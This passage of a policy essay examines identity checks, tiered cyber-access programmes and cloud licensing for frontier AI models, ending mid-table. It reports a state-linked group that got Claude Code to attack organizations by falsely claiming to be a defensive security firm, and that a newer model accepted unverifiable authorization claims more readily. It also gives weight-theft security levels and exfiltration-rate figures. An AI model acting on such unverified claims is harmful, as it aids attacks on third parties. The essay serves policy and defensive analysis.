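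The Decoder reports that the rule covers more than Anthropic's direct customers and could affect the Chinese technology companies ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China, but Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) describes the ownership test as going further than existing restrictions. OpenAI has since tightened its limits on high-risk entities and jurisdictions, according to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure sign-in standards.

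### Judging the purpose and granting a tier

Developers find it hard to judge security work from a request alone, because a defender testing a flaw and a criminal exploiting it may ask the same question. They therefore ask about the applicant's job and past work, then grant access in tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two, called Blue and Red.

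| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | What the applicant needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations | Identity or business check, description of the work, basic account security |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests and the writing of exploits | Organizations, up to 75 users | Evidence of past security work, background checks, stricter account security |
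| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorized tests of systems such as power grids | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authority to test such systems, and a reason why the tier below is not enough |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Sorting vulnerabilities, malware analysis, incident response | Individuals and organizations | Identity or organization check; individuals also need a hardware security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced security assessments and vulnerability research | Organizations | Approval separate from Blue |

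Anthropic's requirements for Red Team Access are the most detailed. An established testing firm can qualify with one credential in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the public register of vulnerabilities. A smaller firm must have been registered for at least a year and have public information about its services, two certified testers, and a client reference or redacted report from the past year. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check with the issuer, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

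Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applicants in two days and Red Team Access applicants in two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Applicants who fall short of a higher tier but qualify for a lower one get the lower tier while the review continues, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. This short wait helps an honest firm that forgot a certificate, but it also lets a dishonest one try repeatedly, so reviewers need to see earlier applications.

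On its application form, OpenAI asks applicants about their organization, its main contact, its existing relationship with OpenAI and its professional use of the models. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen the security of others, and says that buying its products does not guarantee approval.

OpenAI ties its access tiers to particular models. Users without approval can use GPT-6 Astra, one of its most capable general models, for secure coding, but the standard safeguards apply. The Daybreak Blue tier reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but normally not on Astra. Reduced refusals on Astra require the Daybreak Red tier, although Blue users can also get them if their organization has Red approval, except on GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model, requires another approval on top of Red.

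Approval also makes an account more attractive to steal. Individuals in Daybreak must sign in with a physical key that nobody can copy or sync to another device. OpenAI announced this rule for 1 September 2026, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, but later gave existing members until 1 October. Anthropic announced that from 15 December even users in its lowest tier would no longer be able to use long-lived API keys, the secret codes that software uses to sign in. If an organization exceeds its limit on Red Team or Specialized users in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. This gives administrators a strong reason to remove people who have left.

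### Monitoring, suspending and reporting

Identity checks record what an applicant claims it will do, and monitoring can show whether its requests match that claim. A penetration-testing firm might probe one client's network this week and another's next week. If its account were used to probe dozens of unrelated hospitals in one night, a reviewer should ask to see its contracts with them.

To make such a review possible, Anthropic by default keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days and requires data retention for members of its cyber programme. Some large customers are exempt. Retention is a drawback for banks, hospitals and others that promise their clients confidentiality. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* describes an alternative that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, while Anthropic's software checks it for misuse. OpenAI handles Daybreak approval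 and data retention separately, but a customer who uses GPT-6 Cyber without retention must set up a special form of safety processing.

Developers can withdraw access after granting it, sometimes for reasons other than misuse. OpenAI may withdraw an individual's Daybreak approval if the person turns off the required account security. Turning it back on does not restore the approval, and the person has to verify again and go through another review. Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

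The last step, responding to confirmed misuse, is the least developed. If two reviewers agree that an approved firm is using a model to attack hospitals, they can close its account, preserve the records, warn the hospitals and contact the police. But no agency collects such reports from every developer, so another developer might approve the same firm the next morning. American law already requires central reporting in a narrower case. Online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse when they learn of it, and the clearinghouse passes the reports to law enforcement.

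### Sales through a cloud or an app

When a customer uses a model through a cloud company, that company may hold the contract and billing details while the developer knows more about the model's risks. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves decide who can use sensitive cyber functions. A cloud customer applying to Anthropic's programme opens an Anthropic account and runs a command to prove that it administers the cloud account. Anthropic then checks the customer as it would a direct one. OpenAI also requires customers to have its approval to use Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models.

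A complete check also requires that the developer can see what customers do after approval and that someone reviews the safety alerts. On Google's platform for AI agents, customers must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, so on that platform Anthropic admits only organizations with a data-retention exemption.

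When people use a model through an app, another company sits between the developer and the user. Cursor, a programming tool, lets customers apply to Anthropic's programme on behalf of a group of their staff, according to a copy of its documentation published by Tech Dev Notes (2026). Anthropic still decides whether to approve the application, so Cursor does not have to judge whether a customer's security work is genuine.

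Approval does not automatically cover the approved firm's own customers. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the firm's staff use the model and give customers only the finished work, and for defensive products in which customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts, because those customers would be using the restricted functions without having passed a check. OpenAI's Daybreak bars resale and customer-facing use, but a separate partner programme lets approved security companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco build the functions into their products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

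These rules suggest that Fenwright, the hypothetical developer whose customer built a laboratory assistant with thousands of users, should check that customer, a software firm. The firm should check its own users, because it has their names and contracts. Because Fenwright's systems process every request, the firm should attach a code to each one that stays the same for each user but does not reveal the user's identity. OpenAI's API already has a field for such a code. If one user repeatedly asks about making a pathogen more transmissible, Fenwright can then ask the firm to identify and suspend that user, without cutting off thousands of others. For the most hazardous functions, Fenwright should approve each laboratory itself, because a promise from the firm would be too weak.

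| How the end user gets the model | Who knows the user | Who should check |
|---|---|---|
| Account with the developer | Developer | Developer |
| Cloud company's catalogue | Cloud company, through the billing account | Cloud company for ordinary use; developer for restricted functions |
| Service whose staff operate the model | Service firm | Developer checks the firm; the firm checks its clients and their authority over the systems |
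| App in which users write prompts | App company | App company, with a code for each user; developer for restricted functions |
| Reseller | Reseller, if anyone | Reseller under contract; developer refuses resellers that will not identify a user on request |

### How the checks have failed

The largest known failure of these checks involved distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. This can save the developer much of the cost of developing the same abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* gives Anthropic's counts for each company as over 150,000 exchanges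 for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot AI and 13 million for MiniMax. It also says the operations went through commercial proxy services, which relay traffic for others.

These are one competitor's accusations against three others. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published its report, and Fortune (2026) notes that distillation is common in the industry. If the numbers are about right, the accounts were hard to spot because they averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could also reach.

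Limiting each ID to one account would have made the same operation harder. The companies would have needed either 24,000 different IDs or far fewer accounts with much heavier use, which is easier to notice. With 1,000 accounts, for example, they would have needed 16,000 exchanges per account. The limit gives less protection against a smaller operation. At 670 exchanges per account, DeepSeek's alleged share would have needed only about 225 accounts, and a large company could find 225 people willing to lend their passports. Developers therefore also need to look for accounts that share payment details, network addresses or near-identical requests.

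Anthropic eventually found the distillation campaigns, but closing an account does not recover the answers already sent to it, just as stolen weights cannot be taken back. Detecting distillation after 16 million exchanges mainly helps a developer prevent future cases.

Some misuse depends on a false claim of authority. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. The attackers had told the model they worked for a security firm carrying out defensive tests. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the victims and the authorities.

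Better models may not solve this problem by themselves. Anthropic's assessment found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, an earlier and more widely available model. A reviewer can ask for a registration, a certificate and a client reference, while a chatbot has only the user's text. Even with these documents, the developer usually cannot confirm that the owner of each target has agreed to the test. Anthropic requires in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance, but the applicant provides that confirmation.

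Checks can also fail because of ordinary mistakes. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process for Daybreak Blue, removed access from the affected individuals and asked them to apply again. It apologised but did not say how many people the fault had affected. OpenAI also says on *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect the extra identification to prevent all misuse, and that the checks work with its other safeguards.

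### What the law requires of developers

Few laws require developers to identify their users. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but does not specify a customer check. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, mentions limiting API access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure. Signatories could therefore choose a different measure if it adequately addressed the risk.

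California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. It does not require them to verify users or report every suspicious user. US sanctions law affects user checks more directly because it generally forbids American companies to provide services to people and organizations on the government's sanctions lists. A company can break these rules without knowing it, so developers have a reason to screen names and block some countries. But sanctions law does not prescribe a procedure like the one banks follow.

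China comes closest to a general duty to identify users. Its 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", a category that includes AI-generated text, images and sound, require services to verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile or national ID number, and to stop unverified users from publishing information. The rules make it possible to trace who produced a piece of content and apply to harmless uses as well as dangerous ones, so they are a poor model for controlling access to hazardous abilities. However, they show that a government can impose identification on a very large number of users.

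The United States briefly imposed a much stricter test on one developer. The order that halted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including those employed by Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it cut off all users, including Americans.

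Anthropic's usual ID check would not have reliably established citizenship, because it accepts driver's licences and an American licence does not generally prove that the holder is a citizen. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, and says it could also apply to indirect use. For example, a company in Texas might have built Fable into a sales tool that its staff in India use, or into software that sends requests automatically. The law firm therefore advised companies to identify which employees could reach such models and through which tools.

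The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Around the same time, it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. To comply with a similar order without closing its service, a developer would need to record nationality in advance, at least for users of its most capable models. That would mean collecting sensitive information from many people in case the government asks for it.

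### Objections to checking users

Privacy is the most common complaint, because a verified account links a user's conversations to a passport. When Anthropic introduced its check, some users worried that it would store their data or use it for other purposes, according to TechRadar. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* says that face data counts as biometric information under laws such as Illinois's, and that an earlier data exposure involving ID images had already raised concerns about Persona.

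Developers can reply that they check only a few kinds of use, keep the images apart from the conversations and limit what the contractor may do with them. This answers the complaint for someone who chats about a divorce and never applies for cyber access, but the reply is weaker if developers add more reasons for checking users. Anthropic says it may also ask for ID during routine "platform integrity checks", and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that it occasionally asks users for ID and makes no exceptions. Both companies must also answer valid legal demands for data. Data is safest if a company never collects it, which favours keeping only the result of a check and deleting the passport image soon afterwards.

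ID checks also make it harder to speak anonymously, and people may want to ask about a religion, a government or a crime without giving their name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court protected a woman's right to hand out unsigned political leaflets. That constitutional right limits only governments, so a company can demand ID even where a law requiring it might be struck down. The Court has allowed some checks, upholding in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages. A law requiring ID only for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons would have a better chance in court than one requiring it for every chatbot, and would still let people ask most questions anonymously.

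Checks also exclude legitimate users. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and individuals normally cannot apply for the highest tier at either company. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a solo developer on OpenAI's forum describes using a Taiwanese ID in Chinese with an account in English. The system found a mismatch and locked the verification page, so the developer could not try again with a passport. Another thread, *Organization Verification Policy*, discusses whether a Russian ID would qualify, and the reply essentially suggests trying it. These are single complaints and don't show how often the checks fail, but a short staff review could probably have helped the people who made them.

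Anthropic has made some allowance for smaller applicants by letting independent researchers into its lowest tier and accepting several kinds of evidence from small firms. It also announced plans to extend Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of important software, to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries. A security researcher in a country outside the supported regions has no equivalent route. A university or national cybersecurity agency could vouch for such people, so that their access does not depend on their nationality. Developers should also publish how many applicants they refuse in each country, because they face no consequences for refusals that nobody counts.

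Criminals may forge the documents. FinCEN warned US banks in November 2024 that fraudsters were using AI-generated images to defeat identity checks. Asking for the physical document and a live selfie makes forgery harder, but neither helps when someone lends a genuine passport. The higher tiers are harder to enter by fraud because they rely on evidence that takes time to build, such as a year-old registration, a certificate the issuer can confirm and a client who can be reached by phone. An intelligence agency could still create or buy a small security firm, so developers should treat approval as permission to begin monitored work and compare later requests with the clients and tests the firm described.

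A user who fails a check can turn to an open-weight model, so user checks are useful only for abilities that such models don't yet have. Those abilities will change as open-weight models improve. BlueDot Impact suggests that developers could widen access once society has adapted and an ability is no longer dangerous. Developers should also drop an ID check on any work that a model anyone can already download does equally well, because the check collects passports and excludes some honest researchers without stopping many dishonest ones.

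## Making developers check their cloud, and licensing clouds

A developer that checks every user can still lose control of its model if someone steals the weights from the data centre where it runs. Know-your-cloud rules are meant to prevent such thefts. Under the main proposal, a public authority would also decide which hosts qualify for a licence.

Combining developer checks with licensing would also save work. If ten developers each audited eight possible hosts, they would carry out 80 audits and might disagree about the same host. A licensing authority could audit each host once and publish a register for developers to consult.

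### Microsoft's blueprint

Microsoft made the proposal in May 2023. In *Governing AI*, its president, Brad Smith (2023), called it KY3C, for knowing one's cloud, customers and content. Developers of designated, highly capable models would have to use licensed data centres. For sensitive uses, whichever company dealt directly with a customer (the developer, an app maker or the cloud operator) would have to know who that customer was. AI-generated video and audio files would be labelled for the public.

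Smith wanted a new government agency to license the developers of these models and the operators of data centres that test or deploy them. The agency could at first designate models by their training compute. It would then move quickly to designating them by their dangerous capabilities, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute.

To get a licence, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and possibly show that it complied with export controls. It would then have continuing duties:

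- exchange intelligence about threats with the developer and the regulator
- know the customers who use a model for sensitive purposes
- report compute use that looks like a large training run, so that the regulator can investigate (Smith called this "one possible approach")
- help to enforce export controls
- keep a separate means of stopping any AI system that controls critical infrastructure

For example, the data-centre operator could stop an AI system that malfunctioned while running a power grid if the grid company could not. Smith left open which company should collect and keep customer data in each case.

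Smith argued that regulators could not enforce a licence for models without regulating data centres, because model weights are easy to move across borders. Heim and colleagues similarly argue that a compute provider could catch a developer that avoided its reporting duties. Both arguments assume that the developer and its compute provider are independent. When Smith wrote, Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and built a supercomputer with more than 10,000 advanced chips exclusively for it. Under the blueprint, OpenAI would have had to check its own investor, and Microsoft to report on its own partner. A regulator would need its own inspectors in such a case.

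### What Microsoft and its rivals have argued since

In September 2023, Smith (2023) repeated the proposal to a US Senate subcommittee in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* and supported a licensing plan by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. He called licensing "indispensable" in high-risk scenarios, according to Quartz (2023). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already asked Congress to license the most capable models. At the hearing where Altman testified, IBM said that governments should regulate particular uses of AI. Google told the Commerce Department that it preferred to rely on existing regulators. Both companies objected mainly to a new AI agency, so their positions are compatible with security standards that an existing agency could enforce.

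In January 2025, the US government issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips and set security conditions for data centres abroad. Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* supported the requirement for certified, secure data centres. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wanted the government to drop the quantity limits, WorldECR (2025) reports. This position suited Microsoft, which could afford the security work and wanted to sell more abroad. Nvidia, which sells chips to all kinds of operators, had attacked the rule at once, warning that it "threatens to derail innovation and economic growth worldwide", according to GZERO Media.

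By autumn 2026 Smith was talking more about ways to stop an AI system. In Bloomberg's *Microsoft President Backs Deployment of AI Safety Evaluators* (2026), he argued for putting an off-switch in three or four places instead of one. ITPro's *Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules* lists demands for kill switches, incident reports, notice to victims and independent government evaluation of new technology, but not for operator licences.

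### How secure a host should be

A licence needs a standard, and the leading candidate comes from RAND, an American research institute. In a 2024 report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for model weights, each named for the strongest attack the defences should withstand. The researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

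| Level | Attack that the defences should withstand | RAND's sketch of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
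| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A cloud host can have both an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report and still be unable to stop a crime syndicate. The certificate shows that a company manages security risks systematically, and the report covers controls that the company has largely chosen for itself. The Foundation for American Innovation surveyed these and other common standards to find where their assumptions fail for AI. Attackers may steal model weights, sabotage a training run or exploit the chips' built-in software.

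The regulator should match the required security level to the harm a thief could do with the model, since a single level for every model would be wasteful. SL3 is a reasonable minimum for a designated model, because criminals and dishonest employees threaten any valuable file. A model that could substantially help a state build weapons needs SL4 or higher.

No licence could demand SL5 yet. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft, written for a task force that wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft would require developers to cut the network off from the outside world and keep the weights in enclaves with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Nobody could enter the protected areas alone. The draft covers training and internal use. A network with no outside connection could not serve a public chatbot, so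 developers may have to keep their most dangerous models off the market or accept weaker protection for the copies that serve customers.

Some of the necessary technology doesn't exist either. Thiergart and colleagues want chips to protect the weights even from someone who controls the rest of the computer, but the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the computer's main processor. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach this level.

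### How a licence could work

The licence should cover every site that holds usable weights of a designated model, including a developer's own data centre. The US rule of January 2025 required both the owner of the chips and the firm that ran them to have authorization, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The application should also name any landlord that supplies guards or maintenance, so that the assessment covers the landlord's staff.

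The applicant would provide a chart of its owners, a list of sites, a network plan, its rules for staff access, a list of its suppliers and a plan for responding to break-ins. The regulator could borrow its requirements for security evidence from the conditions BIS attached to the January 2025 rule. Operators had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest US baseline for cloud services that hold unclassified government data. They had to store the most advanced weights on devices that no other organization used. Server rooms could not have windows, and each site needed either roving guards around the clock or a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response. Anyone who had worked for the government or military of a country under a US arms embargo could not have unescorted access.

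BIS relied on independent assessors to certify the security measures each year, and could also audit records and facilities itself. Under a licence, the regulator should choose the assessor, even if the operator pays, because an assessor that depends on the operator for future work has a reason to be lenient. Assessors should try to break in as well as read documents. They should also record what share of the machines they tested, since TD Bank's monitoring looked adequate on paper but missed most of its transactions.

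The licensed operator would then monitor how much data leaves the systems that hold the weights. BIS required a stricter interface wherever someone could extract the weights in six months or less. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, or two terabytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the threshold would be about 127 kilobytes a second. If each active user receives 200 bytes of text a second, about 630 simultaneous users would reach it. Any popular service would therefore need the stricter interface. The operator would have to control the form of the outgoing data as well as its volume, because a thief could otherwise disguise weights as ordinary answers.

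Operators can report on chips and customers on a fixed schedule, which was every six months in the US schemes. An operator that suspects a theft should alert the developer and the regulator within hours, before it knows exactly what happened, because copying two terabytes over an unrestricted ten-gigabit connection takes only about 27 minutes.

The regulator should withdraw a licence if an operator deceives an assessor, refuses an inspection, comes under the control of a barred owner or leaves a serious fault unrepaired. BIS could revoke an operator's status and deny it more chips, but its conditions did not cover models already running on the operator's cloud. A licensing law should specify in advance what happens to those models.

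If nobody has exploited a fault, the regulator could give the operator 30 days to repair it. If the fault remains, the regulator could then forbid new models and give developers 90 days to move. If an intruder or hostile owner already has access, the operator should shut the affected systems down at once. The developer should hold the encryption keys, so that it can refuse to unlock stored weights at that site again. An assessor would then confirm that the operator had erased every copy, including the partly trained versions that developers save during training.

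Users also need the service to continue. A developer can easily move a two-terabyte file but may struggle to find thousands of available chips at another licensed host. Developers should therefore have a contract with a second host before an emergency, and services such as hospitals should know how to work without the model for a few days.

### Schemes that have tried parts of this

The United States came closest in October 2024 with a programme for data centres abroad. Under *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024), a data centre that passed a review could receive advanced chips without a separate export licence for each shipment. Four government departments reviewed each application. The host country's government had to give assurances about safe use. The operator had to accept on-site reviews and report every six months on its chips, how it was using them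 and who its customers were.

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 expanded the programme. Hogan Lovells explains that a company from the United States or one of 18 allied countries and territories could apply once for sites in most of the world, while a company from elsewhere needed approval for each country. Companies with the broader approval could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the United States and these allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. American companies with this approval also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. These limits controlled where computing power went but did not protect data centres against theft.

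The rule's ownership test was far stricter than the 25 percent test that American banks use. An approved operator had to report Chinese shareholdings to BIS, except stakes below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower, in companies listed on an allied stock exchange. Operators had until January 2026 to meet the main security requirements, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The requirements are a useful draft, but nobody knows whether they would have prevented thefts or how many operators could have met them.

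The government formally removed both the data-centre programme and the control on weights in November 2026. National Law Review (2026) reports that BIS now expects chip sellers to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers. These records may show who rents the chips, but a data centre that keeps excellent customer records could still have poor security.

The US government has also negotiated conditions with particular buyers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Microsoft, which has invested $1.5 billion in G42, plans to use 200 megawatts of capacity at a data centre in the Emirates, according to Bloomberg. A negotiated approval can be tailored to one buyer, but other operators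 cannot easily learn how to qualify.

European plans have focused on which country's law governs the cloud. The EU's cybersecurity agency began drafting a voluntary certificate for cloud services in 2020. Some drafts reserved the highest grade for providers headquartered in the EU and protected from foreign legal demands. The 2024 draft dropped that condition after opposition from American companies and several member states. The certificate was for cloud services in general and had no special rules for model weights. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is closer to a know-your-cloud rule, because developers who sign it agree to state which attackers their security should stop.

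As a first step, Malaysia's government wants operators to disclose who runs each data centre, where it is and how many AI chips it imports, according to bdnews24's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the duty would cover only chips under US export controls and that the government expected to introduce a data-centre bill in 2027. An analyst quoted in the article warned that operators who only rent out space may know little about who ends up using the chips.

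Operators would also have to disclose their electricity use, but this is weak evidence of how many chips they have. A hall that draws 20 megawatts might be running about 14,000 older chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, or 10,000 newer ones at 2 kilowatts. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) notes that the minister had not said whether operators must give serial numbers or accept inspections. Without either requirement, an operator could export some chips, replace them with cheaper ones, and still report the right number.

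| Scheme | Who must qualify or report | Main checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US data-centre programme, October 2024 | Foreign data centres that want easier access to chips | Security plan, host-government assurances, on-site reviews, half-yearly reports | Removed |
| US Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Owners and operators seeking data-centre authorization | FedRAMP High, annual assessment, protection of weights, ownership and location limits | Removed; BIS had stopped enforcing it in May 2025 |
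| US approvals for Gulf buyers, November 2025 | G42 and Humain | Negotiated security and reporting conditions | Specific to each buyer |
| EU cloud certificate | Cloud providers that volunteer | General cybersecurity, in graded levels | Not specific to AI |
| Malaysian disclosure law | Data-centre operators | Operator, location, electricity use, number of US-controlled chips | Planned |

### Choosing among three hosts

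Suppose Fenwright, the hypothetical developer, needs 4,000 chips for a year to serve a model that could help attackers break into computer systems. Cloud A, the large provider, charges $3.00 per chip-hour. Cloud B, the small specialist in leased halls, charges $2.20. Cloud C belongs to a foreign government's investment fund and charges $1.80. Fenwright would use about 35 million chip-hours, so its annual bill would be about $105 million at Cloud A, $77 million at Cloud B and $63 million at Cloud C.

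Fenwright first has to decide which attackers its host must stop. Foreign intelligence agencies would want this model, so Fenwright chooses SL4. It then asks each host who can enter the server rooms, who can order the staff to hand something over, and whether an independent assessor has checked the answers.

Cloud A can probably show the necessary tests, but Fenwright must ask which of Cloud A's sites will hold the weights. If each site had a 2 percent chance of a theft in a year, and the risks were independent, keeping copies at five sites would bring the chance of at least one theft to almost 10 percent. Fenwright should therefore use the contract to limit the number of copies. If Cloud A also develops rival models, Fenwright should keep the encryption keys away from Cloud A's model developers.

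At Cloud B, the landlord's guards can open the doors and other customers share the storage machines. Cloud B offers to build a locked area with its own guards and separate storage for $9 million. Fenwright would still be about $19 million better off than at Cloud A, so Cloud B becomes a serious choice if it passes an SL4 assessment after the work. Fenwright should not send the weights based on a promise to finish the work later.

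Cloud C may have newer buildings and better guards than the other two, but its owner can order the staff to cooperate. Encryption does not remove this risk, because the chips must decrypt the weights to use them. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the makers of commercial AI chips do not claim to protect the chips from physical attack. If the owner's intelligence service is among the attackers Fenwright fears, Cloud C cannot meet the standard for this model. It could still host an older model that would give a thief little advantage.

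Fenwright could make the wrong choice by picking the cheaper cloud. Suppose Cloud C adds five percentage points to the annual chance of theft, and a theft would cost Fenwright $500 million in lost business. Its expected loss would rise by $25 million, less than the $42 million it saves by avoiding Cloud A. But if criminals then did $5 billion of damage to other people, the expected public loss would rise by $250 million. The strongest argument for a legal duty is that a developer that counts only its own losses may reasonably choose a host that is too dangerous for everyone else.

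A good host would not protect everything that Fenwright wants to keep secret. A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security* said that some developers still keep weights on researchers' own machines, which an operator's licence would not cover. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds that an employee can reveal some valuable techniques in a short conversation. Know-your-cloud rules therefore need to be combined with similar checks on the developer's own offices and staff.

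### Objections and replies

One objection to licensing is that it would protect companies like Microsoft, which proposed it, from competition. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If compliance costs an operator $10 million a year, that adds about a tenth of a cent per chip-hour for a cloud with a million chips, but 23 cents for one with 5,000, which is more than 10 percent of Cloud B's price. Customers might then leave small clouds that were safe.

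Smith replied that an operator need not be a giant cloud company, that developers would have several vendors to choose from, and that a developer could license its own infrastructure. So the law would not exclude small operators, but they might not be able to afford the licence. The regulator could help by licensing single sites instead of whole companies, accepting evidence from earlier audits and deciding applications by a fixed deadline. Public funding for small operators' first assessments would also help, and would cost little compared with the theft of a frontier model.

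Experience with export controls suggests that rules based on nationality could distort competition more than security standards do. Under the Diffusion Rule, companies outside the allied group that wanted a lot of computing power had to seek national approval or work with an approved company from the group, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. The November 2026 rule exempts qualifying American companies from its licence requirement for chips sent to Malaysia. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that analysts expect demand to shift towards American customers and operators without links to China. These forecasts were made as the rule took effect, but a licensing law should still reject an owner because of the access it could demand, and give no automatic advantage to domestic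 companies.

Concentration could also make security worse. If a handful of clouds hosted every frontier model, a flaw in one provider's software could expose several developers, and an outage could stop services around the world. Requiring a second host reduces the damage from an outage but creates another copy of the model that could be stolen. One compromise is to keep an encrypted backup at a different company and release the keys only when the main host fails.

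Governments outside the United States may object that an American licence would let Washington decide which data centres they can use. The order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026 made this worry concrete. Smith acknowledged in July that people abroad would not buy American services without confidence in "continuity of supply", Fortune (2026) reports. American decisions already affect hosting in Malaysia. After the United States blacklisted the cloud company Megaspeed and six related entities in November 2026, the Malaysian government told the country's operators not to host them, according to The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026).

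In 2023, Smith proposed that countries recognise each other's safety decisions, as they do for aircraft that fly between Brussels and New York. This would work best for the physical and technical tests, which an assessor can repeat anywhere. Countries will find it harder to agree on which governments count as attackers, since each tends to trust itself. An agreement could at least require a country to give notice and time to move before withdrawing recognition from a host in another country, except during an active theft.

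Open-weight models are different because their hosts have no secret weights to protect. Smith acknowledged that lawmakers would have to consider how licensing would affect open-source models, and BIS exempted intentional publication from its security conditions. A law should likewise exempt hosts of published models, because requiring every small company that runs one to hold a licence would impose large costs without making the weights secret again.

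That exemption could create a perverse incentive, because a developer facing $10 million a year in security costs could avoid them by publishing its weights. Anyone, including thieves, could then get the weights the licence was supposed to protect. Lawmakers therefore need a separate rule for publishing weights. If a model is dangerous enough to require a licensed host, its developer should have to show that releasing the weights would be safe before it can use the exemption.

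## Setting the threshold for checking compute customers

Know-your-cloud rules protect a model that already exists. Learning who is training a new one requires checking the customers who rent compute, most of whom are researchers and small firms that could never afford to train a frontier model. Egan and Heim argue that monitoring every customer would yield too much information to be useful and burden industry for little benefit. They therefore propose a threshold above which a provider would have to carry out the full check.

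### What to measure

Lawmakers can define a large customer in several ways. They need a measure that someone can observe early enough to act on.

| Measure | Who can observe it | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
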